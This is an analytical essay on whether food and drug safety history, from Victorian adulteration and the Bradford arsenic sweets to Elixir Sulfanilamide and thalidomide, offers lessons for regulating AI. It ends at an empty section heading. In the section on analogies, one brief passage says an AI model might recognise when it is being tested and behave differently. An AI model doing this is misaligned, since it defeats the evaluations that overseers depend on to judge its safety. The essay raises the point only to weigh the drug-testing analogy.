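# Does humanity have a track record of building safe and beneficial systems? The evidence from food and medicine, and what it says about AI

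## The claim, the objections and the terms

People who argue about advanced artificial intelligence often appeal to history. Some say that societies have learned to make dangerous things safe, and they point to food and medicine, two industries that once routinely poisoned customers and now mostly do not. Others draw examples from the same industries of companies that hid harm and governments that acted late. Both sides are arguing from a track record, which here means the full history of outcomes in a field, including failures, used as evidence about what will happen next.

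### An exchange in 2023

In 2023, readers had a short version of the dispute in their comments on *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal by the AI safety company Conjecture for AI systems that reason roughly as people do. Conjecture complained that developers get new abilities by putting more computing power into systems whose inner workings nobody understands, so nobody can tell beforehand what the next system will be able to do. The company wanted to build AI systems from parts that engineers understand, and to keep the systems' abilities within the human range.

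Conjecture gave a historical reason why a human range would help. People, it wrote, have a great deal of experience in building broadly beneficial and safe systems "while operating in the human capabilities regime", meaning as long as the agents inside the system are no more capable than humans. On this reasoning, existing arrangements work tolerably well with human beings in them, so an AI that has human abilities and fails in human ways could replace a person without changing the result much. What people already know about managing each other would then apply to the AI too. A footnote attributed the advantage to familiarity and did not claim that humans are reliably good. It said we know roughly where human thinking works, or at least where the damage stays within acceptable limits.

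Wei Dai, one of the readers, replied that humanity does not know how to build safe and beneficial systems, and that this is a large part of the present trouble. He said that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose most powerful leaders behave safely, and that even organisations with AI safety as their stated purpose were racing to build stronger systems. In *Questions about Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, three other readers took up his comment and asked Conjecture for examples of the knowledge it claimed to have. Someone replying to them assumed that "systems" meant institutions such as courts, governments, corporations and universities.

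Another reader offered Wei Dai a modest defence of the claim, arguing that commerce may be degrading our food, but food companies no longer knowingly and routinely put poison in it, and that medicine, despite its faults, now seems to do more good than harm. Both are big improvements on Victorian times. According to The Victorian Web, the investigator Dr Hassall found considerable quantities of alum in half the bread he examined. This reader was not convinced that the improvement helps with AI. A third reader posted counterexamples, including sesame, the flour-whitening chemical alloxan and a long list of drugs withdrawn after going on sale.

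The participants were partly arguing about different things, since Wei Dai's complaint was about corporations and the reply was about products. A loaf can be safe even if the baker would cheat given the chance, because inspectors or courts constrain him. Safe bread is therefore compatible with Wei Dai's complaint, and suggests that some of the credit belongs to institutions outside the companies. The list of withdrawn drugs is also ambiguous, because each drug on it went wrong but somebody noticed and acted.

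Lina Khan made a more political version of the claim in the autumn of 2026, just after President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord under which the companies would largely police themselves. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, from 2021 to 2025, objected in a *New York Times* article, *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the AI Giants*. She argued that self-regulation assumes America cannot manage risk through democratic government, when the country has a history of "successfully building and regulating powerful new technologies, from railroads to nuclear energy". In an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she named two practices worth copying: the supervision of banks, in which officials monitor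 risk from inside, and the mandatory testing of drugs before sale.

Khan's version withstands Wei Dai's objection better than Conjecture's does, because it relies on governments to make companies behave well rather than on companies choosing to. But her claim depends heavily on the word "successfully", and she gives no measure of success for any of the industries she names.

### Yes, no, and beside the point

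The dispute mixes three questions that need different evidence: whether the record is good, what made it good or bad, and whether it carries over to AI. Counts of deaths and illnesses over time help show whether the record is good. Finding the cause requires comparing periods, countries or firms under different rules. Whether the record carries over depends on facts about AI that the history of food and medicine can't supply. Someone could consistently believe that food became much safer, that inspection was the reason, and that nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI model.

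The case for yes is strongest when it rests on public rules. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, makes this case with restaurants. He is answering David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who had warned of long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that anyone selling sandwiches in San Francisco faces more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. He adds that this is less true since California passed a law on advanced AI, but still holds at the federal level. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier than small shops, and that rules somewhat limit the number of restaurants, but he thinks the public is obviously better off with food safety rules. The number of restaurants is decent evidence that an industry can operate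 under safety rules, but it doesn't show that the rules prevent illness, which Kahn assumes.

The case against humanity's record is mainly that regulation comes too late. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that regulation of a technology almost always comes well after the damage. Hydraulic gold mining, which blasted hillsides apart with jets of water, had devastated the Sacramento Valley by the time a court in effect outlawed it in 1884. The stock market crashed in 1929, and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed in 1934. The United States had no Occupational Safety and Health Administration until 1970. On this reading, societies learn from casualties, so they need to survive their first mistakes. The article also reports that some AI leaders worry a similar delay with AI might leave regulation too late to work.

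The same commentator still agrees with Khan that governments should enforce the laws they have, since a rule can arrive forty years late and still work. Whether that counts as a good record depends on how much harm people suffered in the meantime and how much of it anyone could undo. Those two questions are the main disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI.

Another objection is that none of this matters much, because advanced AI is a different kind of thing. Conjecture itself held this view. In the same paragraph that praises our experience with safe systems, the company says that normal laws and regulations will not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Laws are based on the assumption that there are limits to what the people under them can do, and Conjecture argued that nobody has a way to ensure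 that an AGI will stay inside those limits. If that is right, even a perfect safety record in food and medicine would not be a reason to feel safe about AGI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position in between. He wrote in June 2026 that the best comparison for AI is with cars, airplanes or drugs, "at least at the current stage". He added that the most powerful systems may come, perhaps relatively soon, to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". So the comparison with drugs might hold for today's models but fail for later ones. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, picked out the passage about nuclear materials.

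### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, we start with one thing, such as a drug, that has certain features and a certain outcome. Another thing, such as an AI model, shares some of those features, so we conclude that it will probably have the same outcome. The shared features, however many there are, support this conclusion only if they produced the outcome in the original case.

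Suppose that testing before sale made drugs safer. Testing can do this because the tablet sold has the same chemistry as the tablet tested, and because human bodies are similar enough for results in a few thousand patients to be some guide to the next million. The drug example is evidence that testing would make AI safer only to the extent that AI has similar features. Drug companies and AI companies also both have investors, lobbyists and large research budgets, but these similarities don't strengthen the inference.

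Likewise, some differences between medicines and AI matter more to the analogy than others. It doesn't matter much that people swallow tablets and not language models. The analogy is weaker if a developer alters its model every few weeks, because the version in use is then no longer the version that passed the tests. It is also weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, as no tablet can, because it may then behave differently. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

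Amodei's comparison shows how easy it is to overlook the relevant feature. He says that cars, airplanes and drugs resemble AI because the economy depends on them and they can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. That is a good reason to want regulation but no reason to expect it to succeed, because something other than their danger made airplanes safe.

The same test determines whether good and bad outcomes in food and medicine carry over to AI. If a drug's dangers stayed hidden because only the manufacturer had the data, and only AI developers have the data on their models, there is reason to expect similar trouble with AI, however different drugs and models are in other ways. It is easy to apply the test strictly to evidence one dislikes and loosely to the rest.

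### The trouble with choosing food and medicine

The reader who brought up food and medicine in 2023 was looking for signs of improvement, and these are two places where one would look for them, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that ten of twenty dangerous industries became much safer and ten did not. Someone who picked two from the first ten would see a perfect record but learn nothing about the odds for a twenty-first industry. A critic who started with tobacco would see only failures.

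Khan's own examples show how much the verdict depends on which cases are chosen. She counts railroads, banks, drugs and nuclear power as successes and social media as a failure. Meta began self-governance initiatives around 2018, and she writes that jury trials have since revealed that the company was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* reports that she told ABC News that technology companies' efforts to regulate themselves were "a proven failure". She would presumably reply that the contrast is her point, since government regulated the first group and the social media companies regulated themselves. That is a reasonable hypothesis about causes, but testing it also requires cases that could count against it, in which a government agency was in charge and the harm happened anyway.

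Banking might be one. People can use it to support either side, depending on the year they start counting from. Khan lists it among the successes, while the Los Angeles Times commentator uses it as an example of delay, because the Federal Reserve dates from 1913 but had no effective oversight of the banks until the Banking Act of 1935, after the crisis of 1933.

Selection also happens inside an industry. The drugs on a pharmacy's shelves today are the ones that nobody has withdrawn, so judging medicine by them leaves out most of the failures, which a track record has to include. Food and medicine are still worth studying because their histories are long and well documented, and include some very bad episodes alongside the improvements. They are probably favourable cases, though. Almost everyone eats and takes medicines, so many people could notice harm, and governments have had more than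 a century of practice at regulating them.

### Terms, and four questions for every case

Net benefit is the good a product or system does minus the harm. A product can have a net benefit and still be unsafe for some people, like a medicine that saves most patients and kills a few. Net benefit also doesn't show whether the people who gain are the same people who are harmed. The 2023 remark about medicine was a claim about net benefit, while the one about food was a claim about safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also thinking in terms of net benefit when he said, in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times commentator, that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of what AI offers.

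In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and oversees most food. Its treatment of new drugs is the standard example of approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to allow or refuse the next step, usually sale. The most important kind of test is the randomized trial, which assigns people to a treatment or a comparison by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Post-market surveillance means watching for harm after a product is on sale, through reports, databases and further studies. It is needed because trials end and may miss rare harms. Much of it consists of collecting adverse events, which are harmful outcomes recorded after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused them. A heart attack a week after a patient starts a new pill is an adverse event even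 if the pill did not cause it.

US law exempts a food ingredient from additive approval if it is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Food companies also rely on third-party audits, which are inspections by a body outside both the company and the government, though the company often chooses and pays the auditor. The AI companies' 2026 accord also calls for external auditors. It applies to the makers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

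We can compare a Victorian loaf with a modern painkiller by asking what went wrong, who knew, what changed, and whether harm fell.

An account of what went wrong has to name a mechanism, since only a mechanism can carry over to another field. It also has to establish who knew, and when, in order to distinguish ignorance, concealment and inaction, which need different remedies. More testing helps when nobody knows about the harm. It would have done little for coal miners, because doctors had identified black lung disease by the middle of the nineteenth century, yet coal dust did not come under federal oversight until 1969. If Khan is right about Meta, the company knew things the public didn't, which calls for disclosure or lawsuits.

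The change may be a statute, a court order, as with hydraulic mining, a new technique, or a shift in what customers will buy. Whether harm fell is the hardest of the four questions to answer. A fall in harm after a new law may have begun before the law or have another cause. Recorded adverse events can rise because a product is hurting more people, because more people are using it, or only because doctors have become better at reporting.

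## Food adulteration in Victorian Britain and the first food laws

The reader who defended humanity's record in 2023 assumed that Victorian food companies routinely put poison in food. This claim is easy to check because chemists were testing shop food and publishing the results decades before Parliament did much about adulteration.

### What dealers added, and why it paid

In 1820 the London chemist Friedrich Accum wrote in *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons* that he could hardly name a food that dealers did not adulterate, which meant stretching or disguising it with something cheaper. Some adulteration, such as fake pepper, only cheated customers of their money, but some was dangerous. Suppliers sold brewers an extract of cocculus indicus, a poisonous berry, to make beer more intoxicating, and claimed it was for tanners and dyers. Bakers used flour containing alum,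 a mineral salt, to make light white bread from half-spoiled material. Medicines were adulterated too. Good Peruvian bark, a fever remedy, cost about twelve shillings a pound, while London mills supplied apothecaries with bark powder at three or four.

According to *Sophistication Detected* (1991), a historical study, food adulteration flourished where a lot of money was at stake in each unit sold, where colouring could make a food more attractive, and where treatment could rescue stock that was going off.

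Accum thought many sellers did not know what they were selling. A flavouring called "flash" was sold to brandy merchants as burnt sugar and isinglass, but it contained hot pepper. Manufacturers split the work between separate workshops, partly to keep it secret, and Accum regretted that the division of labour behind Britain's industrial success also hid its frauds. He complained that a highwayman could hang for stealing a few shillings while a man who slowly poisoned a whole community went free. Some people defended leniency towards large breweries and distilleries because these businesses paid so much tax.

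Accum's book sold over a thousand copies in its first month, according to the National Library of Israel's *Frederick Accum and the "Death In the Pot"*. It also made him enemies, and the Library of Congress (2024) links their anger to his retreat to Berlin, where he spent the rest of his life. The law changed little. Monier-Williams (1951), in *Historical Aspects of the Pure Food Laws*, found that in 1851 there was almost no official control over the purity of food, apart from a few statutes on beer, bread, tea and coffee.

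### Hassall's counts

Accum had given examples of adulteration, but nobody had counted how often it occurred until the early 1850s, when Thomas Wakley, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, commissioned an inquiry. An 1856 notice, *The Lancet Sanitary Commission*, reports that Wakley claimed credit for conceiving the inquiry, paying for it and bearing the legal risk. The physician Arthur Hill Hassall carried it out by examining food from ordinary shops under a microscope, which could reveal ground chicory root in coffee or potato starch in arrowroot, and he consulted a chemist when necessary. The journal then printed the sellers' names and addresses.

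Hassall, in *Food Adulterations*, his collected reports of 1855, gave results such as these:

| Food | Samples | Adulterated | Main adulterant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread (two series) | 49 | 49 | Alum |
| Mustard | 42 | 42 | Wheat flour and turmeric |
| Ground coffee (first series) | 34 | 31 | Chicory |
| Vinegar (second series) | 28 | 21 | Sulphuric acid |
| Milk | 26 | 11 | Water |

The bread figure is worse than that in The Victorian Web, which reports considerable quantities of alum in half the loaves. When some bakers disputed the results, Hassall tested flour they used and found alum in it too. Altogether he examined about 3,000 samples between 1850 and 1856, and about 65 per cent contained adulterants.

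Most adulteration was fraud rather than poisoning. Hassall said the most common kind was adding cheap material for bulk and weight, and he found none of the chalk or sheep's brains that people believed milkmen added to milk. But some colourings were poisonous. He found red lead in cayenne pepper and curry powder, copper salts in pickles and preserves, and a green compound of copper and arsenic in children's sweets. Poisonous additives were therefore routine in pickles and coloured sweets, but much less so in coffee.

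### The Bradford sweets

The worst known poisoning of the period began in October 1858, when a druggist's assistant supplied arsenic by mistake to Joseph Neal, who made peppermint lozenges. Neal replaced some of the sugar with powdered gypsum, known in the Bradford trade as "daft". This was an ordinary way to save money, since sugar cost 6½d a pound and gypsum about a halfpenny. When he ran out of gypsum, he sent his lodger to a druggist in Shipley, five miles away. The druggist was ill in bed, and his assistant, a few weeks into the job, knew only that the daft was in a barrel in the attic. The attic held two identical barrels, and the one containing arsenic had its label on the bottom. The assistant took twelve pounds of white powder from that barrel.

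Several people then noticed signs that something was wrong but did not stop the sale. The man who mixed the sweets found the paste unusually smooth and began vomiting. Neal tasted the lozenges and vomited too. William Hardaker, the market trader who bought them, saw that they were the wrong colour and negotiated a discount of a halfpenny a pound. On Saturday 30 October he sold about a thousand sweets from his stall. He also ate some and went home ill.

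The police at first thought cholera had caused the deaths. On the Sunday a constable connected them to the sweets, and that night the chief constable sent bellmen through the town to warn people and had notices posted before morning. An analyst later found at least eleven grains of arsenic in each lozenge; four and a half could kill a man. Twenty or twenty-one people died and more than 200 fell ill.

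No one was convicted. The use of gypsum was an open secret in the trade, and the arsenic was sold by mistake. But the fraud made that mistake possible, because it led a sweetmaker to buy white powder from a shop that also stocked poison. An Act of 1851 already required sellers to record each sale of arsenic, but it did not help here because the seller thought he was selling gypsum.

### Four Acts, and why the first did little

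*British Food Journal Volume 54 Issue 2 1952* (1952) recounts that newspapers took up Hassall's findings and a House of Commons committee heard evidence in 1855. Parliament passed a general law in 1860, after the Bradford poisonings. It punished anyone who knowingly sold food containing something harmful, or who sold adulterated food as pure.

The act was nearly useless. The first offence required proof of what the seller knew, so nobody could have been convicted of it for the arsenic in Bradford. The fine was £5. Local authorities could appoint a public analyst, a chemist who tested food for them, but they didn't have to, and fewer than twenty seem to have done so. Analysts had no power to collect food themselves. A customer had to become suspicious, complain and pay for the test, but an effective adulterant gives customers no reason to be suspicious.

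The Act of 1872 gave inspectors the power to take samples. Its successor, the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875* (Irish Statute Book), let medical officers, several kinds of inspector and police constables obtain samples and pass them to the analyst. Officials could now find offences that no customer had noticed. Councils still varied widely in how hard they tried. An Act of 1899 (also in the Irish Statute Book) required them to appoint an analyst and take samples, and let central government act if a council failed to do so.

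Enforcement remained patchy even then. *Food Safety Regimes in Scotland, 1899–1914* describes local business interests obstructing the law more in small towns and the countryside than in big cities with more varied trades. The medical weekly *The Hospital* reviewed the official returns for England and Wales in *Food Adulteration in 1902* (1903). Analysts found 6,281 adulterated samples, authorities started proceedings over 3,556, and courts imposed 2,928 penalties, averaging under £2 10s. In Walsall a magistrate dismissed a case over milk with 7 per cent added water and called the prosecution paltry.

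### What the analysts' figures can prove

The 1875 Act also required every analyst to report his results each quarter, and councils sent copies to central government, so a long national series exists. The *Annual report of Medical Officer of Health for 1909* prints it for England and Wales. Analysts found 16.2 per cent of samples adulterated in 1877–81. The share fell in every five-year period after that, to 8.5 per cent in 1902–06, and was the same in 1908.

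The halving over thirty years may not mean that food improved, because inspectors chose the samples instead of taking them at random, and they took more over time. One local *Report on the sanitary condition and vital statistics during the year 1910* lists 42 bad samples out of 201 in 1899 and 52 out of 617 in 1908. The rate fell from 20.9 to 8.4 per cent, even though inspectors found ten more bad samples. Shops may have become more honest, or inspectors may have started with the shops they suspected and later sampled the others.

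The term "adulterated" is also imprecise. It covered food that merely fell below a standard, so watery milk and poisoned pickles counted alike. But it missed people who cheated carefully. According to *The Hospital*, milk producers in 1902 were diluting or skimming good milk until it only just met the official minimum, so an analyst would pass it.

The series starts after the law did, so Hassall's counts are the closest thing to a baseline. The share of mustard samples found adulterated fell from 100 per cent in his counts to 5.1 per cent in the 1902 returns, but some of that fall may be due to a change of definition. *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, reviewing a legal handbook in 1895, noted that selling a mixture of mustard and wholesome condiment as mustard no longer counted as adulteration. Coffee is a better comparison because the same reviewer still counted selling unlabelled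 chicory mixtures as an offence. The share of adulterated coffee samples fell from about nine in ten to 7.3 per cent, and differences in sampling are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

The analysts' percentages are good evidence that fraud declined, but weaker evidence that food made fewer people ill. The Victorian Web quotes an official estimate that a fifth of butcher's meat in 1862 came from animals that were considerably diseased or had died of disease. Infected meat and dirty milk could sicken people even if nobody had added anything to them, and the percentages were not designed to measure that illness.

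### Arsenic in the beer, 1900

Twenty-five years after the 1875 Act, beer containing arsenic poisoned more than 6,000 people in the Midlands and north-west England and killed more than 70 of them. A manufacturer had made sulphuric acid contaminated with arsenic, another firm used the acid to make brewing sugar, and brewers put the sugar in their beer. Accum had described the same kind of problem, but in this case nobody was trying to disguise anything.

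Doctors took about four months to recognise the poisoning. The patients had weak muscles and numb hands and feet, and many were heavy drinkers, so their doctors diagnosed nerve damage from alcohol. Ernest Reynolds, a Manchester physician, identified arsenic in the beer. Investigators then found that arsenic had also been getting into beer by other routes, probably for decades.

Public analysts had the legal power to catch this, but they mostly looked for frauds they already knew about. The national figures did not show it either. The City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* gives 8.8 per cent adulterated for both 1900 and 1901.

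In 1903, a royal commission under the physicist Lord Kelvin recommended limiting arsenic to one hundredth of a grain in a gallon of beer or a pound of solid food. Like the Act of 1860, the recommendation followed deaths from poisoning. A single Bradford lozenge had held over a thousand times as much arsenic as the commission would allow in a pound of food. Analysts could test food and beer against a numerical limit, and the result didn't depend on anyone's intentions.

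### Wiley's volunteers and the American law

The United States was even slower to act. According to the Library of Congress, members of Congress proposed more than 100 food bills between 1880 and 1906, while the states passed differing rules that complicated trade between them.

Hassall had mainly established what was in food, but Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to know whether common preservatives harmed people. From 1902 he fed them to volunteers from the department, who became known as the Poison Squad. The substances included formaldehyde, according to Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. Testing a few healthy young men could not show what small doses do to a child over many years, but it attracted a lot of publicity. According to American Heritage, the public read that the men were nauseated and losing weight. In 1906 Upton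 Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* also made readers disgusted with Chicago's meat plants.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act that year. It banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs, and Wiley's bureau, the forerunner of the FDA, enforced it. The act did not require anyone to test a product before selling it. In 1916 the bureau analysed Clark Stanley's snake oil and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine.

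### Law, chemistry, brands or richer customers

Law and chemistry together probably caused most of the decline in fraud, and some of the best evidence is in Hassall's book, from before the general Acts. Coffee sellers already faced a £100 fine for selling chicory mixtures without a label. Hassall bought 34 coffees and found three genuine. He published his results, went back to the same shops within days, and found nine genuine. Unlabelled mixtures fell from ten to two. Pepper also improved after some dealers were convicted. These changes were much too quick for rising incomes or new kinds of shop to explain. They were also incomplete, because most of the coffee sellers put a "mixture" label on the packet and still handed it to customers who had asked for coffee.

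Chemistry alone had done little to stop adulteration. Accum published tests that an amateur could perform, yet thirty years later Hassall still found alum in every loaf he tested. Better analysis also helped the cheats, as the milk producers of 1902 showed. Analysis became much more useful once officials could take samples and prosecute.

Brands may also have helped, because a famous brand or a large retailer has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous stall. But they did not guarantee purity in the 1850s, when 28 of 29 packaged coffees were adulterated and Hassall found coloured earth in cocoa from both Cadbury and Fry. A reputation for purity is worth more once somebody can check it, and a firm that already sells pure food may want the law to burden its rivals. The ketchup manufacturer Henry Heinz was among the campaigners for the American Act, according to Scientific American's *How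 a Chemist and His ‘Poison Squad’ Inspired the First Food Safety Regulations*. The effect of brands is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the law.

Richer customers could afford to refuse the cheapest bread, which must have reduced some of the demand for fillers. But paying more did not ensure pure food when buyers couldn't recognise it. Hassall wrote that genuine mustard could scarcely be bought at any price. Ten of his 28 samples of isinglass, a setting agent made from fish, were plain gelatine. These cost at least 10d an ounce, while some shops sold real isinglass for 8d.

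## Testing drugs before sale

Under the American law of 1906, officials who wanted to stop the sale of a medicine had to prove in court that its label was false. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this was. The Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud, so the government had to prove what the seller knew. It lost its case against the seller of Banbar, a horsetail extract for diabetes, even after showing the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. Britain's food law of 1860 also required proof of what the seller knew.

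Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the drug company. Congress adopted it in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug disaster ended years of deadlock over a bill.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory then checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell.

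Nobody checked whether Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous before it was sold, and the law did not require anyone to. According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the product was 72 per cent diethylene glycol, which causes kidney failure. Medical journals had already published studies suggesting that diethylene glycol damages the kidneys, and a few simple animal experiments would have shown that the mixture was deadly.

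Massengill began sending out the elixir in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. Its inspectors found that Massengill had already telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted that the company send a second telegram with that warning.

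Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for the bottles. Some druggists had sold the elixir to people whose names they didn't know, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A woman in East St. Louis told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but she had thrown it out of a window, and he found it unbroken in the alley with enough left to kill a child. A South Carolina doctor said that none of his patients had died, but an inspector who listened to local talk found a bottle with his label on a fresh grave and learned that four of the doctor's patients were dead.

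The FDA had no power to seize a medicine for being poisonous, so it charged Massengill with misbranding. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency could not legally have recovered it. Massengill paid the maximum fine of $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. The firm's owner said that there had been no manufacturing error and that he did not feel responsible, and Watkins killed himself.

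Meadows puts the deaths at 107, while AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* gives 105. Patients drank just under six of the 240 gallons that Massengill made. At the same number of deaths per gallon, the rest would have killed about 4,200 people. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* similarly estimates that seizing the drug saved as many as 4,000 lives. The real number would probably have been lower, because some bottles would have gone unused and doctors were already spreading warnings.

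The poisonings came from ignorance rather than concealment, at least until the first telegrams. That ignorance would have been easy to correct, so the remedy was fairly obvious. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

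### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

Under the new law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object to its application within sixty days. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who joined the agency in August 1960, recalled in an account for the FDA that on the fifty-ninth day somebody would check that a letter had gone out about any drug that worried the reviewers. She understood that a drug had once become legal to sell because nobody had written in time.

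Kelsey already knew the danger of untested medicines because, as a graduate student in 1937, she had worked in the Chicago team that confirmed which ingredient in Massengill's elixir was poisonous (UChicago Medicine, *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*). In September 1960, her supervisors gave her an application for a sleeping pill, thalidomide, because they thought it would be easy. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had developed the drug, and the William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell it in America. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, and that doctors widely prescribed it for morning sickness.

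Kelsey thought Merrell's claims were more glowing than the evidence justified. The company had sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The pharmacologist reviewing the application pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival of large doses might be weak evidence of safety. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which paused the review deadline, and Merrell sent more material.

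Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May Kelsey wrote to him that the company had not been forthright, and he complained to her superior that her letter was somewhat libellous.

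The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Researchers had recently learned that some drugs harm a fetus or newborn because it cannot break them down as an adult can. Thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves within a few months, so exposure throughout pregnancy might injure a child. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study but offered to print a warning on the label. It kept pressing for approval before Christmas, when sedatives apparently sold well.

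On 30 November 1961, during Merrell's fifth attempt at approval, Murray told the FDA that the German company was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Nobody knows how many children were affected worldwide, but estimates range from roughly 8,000 (UChicago Medicine) to more than 10,000 (*Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*). More than 2,500 were German, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States. The country had about three times West Germany's population, so similar sales there would probably have harmed thousands of children.

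Delay protected Americans from thalidomide. The company could not sell the drug until it showed that it was safe, and while it waited, doctors elsewhere found out what the drug did. People often credit Kelsey with spotting the danger, but she said that the news surprised her, and that her objections were theoretical and rested on the absence of evidence that the drug was safe. Routine tests would not have helped much, since rodents tolerated thalidomide well. In effect, the United States learned from injured children in Germany and Australia, and a country that is the first to use a product cannot count on such a warning.

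The law controlled the sale of new drugs but barely regulated their distribution for "investigation". Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty investigators, and the agency assumed that nobody else had the drug. When Kelsey's colleagues demanded the full list in April 1962, it named more than 1,000 doctors. The company had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not worry much about keeping records. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* puts the number of American patients at nearly 20,000. Ten of the 17 American cases came from these supplies, and many of the patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

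### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and had won little support for a new law. His staff learned about Kelsey's dealings with Merrell and leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October, without the price controls Kefauver had wanted.

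Several of the new rules were direct responses to thalidomide. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had failed to act. The company also had to show the FDA its animal results and its plans before giving a new drug to people, report serious side effects at once, and make sure that patients consented, though the law allowed some exceptions to consent.

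The biggest change required companies to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. This rule would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since there was little doubt that it worked as a sedative. The case for the rule came from Kefauver's hearings, where pharmacologists had explained how poor the typical drug study was.

The amendments also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, which helped show how much difference the rule made. Thirty panels of experts reviewed about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969 and found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed. After more data, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

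Those drugs had been on sale for years, some for more than two decades. Doctors had prescribed them, and patients had presumably felt better, as people with many kinds of illness do whatever they take. Ordinary use had not revealed that the drugs were worthless, just as it had not revealed the chicory in Victorian coffee. Showing that a medicine doesn't work usually takes a randomized trial.

### From animals to the pharmacy

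*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the current system. A company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The agency and an ethics board must complete their reviews before the trials can begin. The trials normally run in three phases, set out in the table below. The company then submits all its evidence, including data on manufacturing, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug and what the label must say.

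The last column gives the share of development programmes that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The figures come from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis by Norstella, which sells data to the drug industry.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | A few people, usually healthy | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 47% |
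| Phase II | Small groups of patients | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 28% |
| Phase III | Larger groups of patients | Does it work, and what harm does it do? | 55% |
| FDA review | Nobody new | Does the evidence justify selling it? | 92% |

Testing a drug in animals, and then in a few volunteers on small doses, should reveal whether it is poisonous before thousands of patients take it. This order limits how many people a bad drug can hurt. Merrell reversed it by distributing thalidomide to nearly 20,000 people while the FDA was still asking for basic evidence.

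Animal tests are only a rough guide to how drugs will work in people, though. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* is a systematic review of treatments for sudden injuries that had worked in small rodents. Of the 83 drug therapies that went on to human trials and whose outcomes its reviewers could trace, only three were new drugs that won approval, without caveats, for the use tested in the animals. Sudden injuries may be an unusually hard field. But good results in animals can also mislead about safety, as they did with thalidomide, which passed its rodent tests.

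### How often developers are wrong

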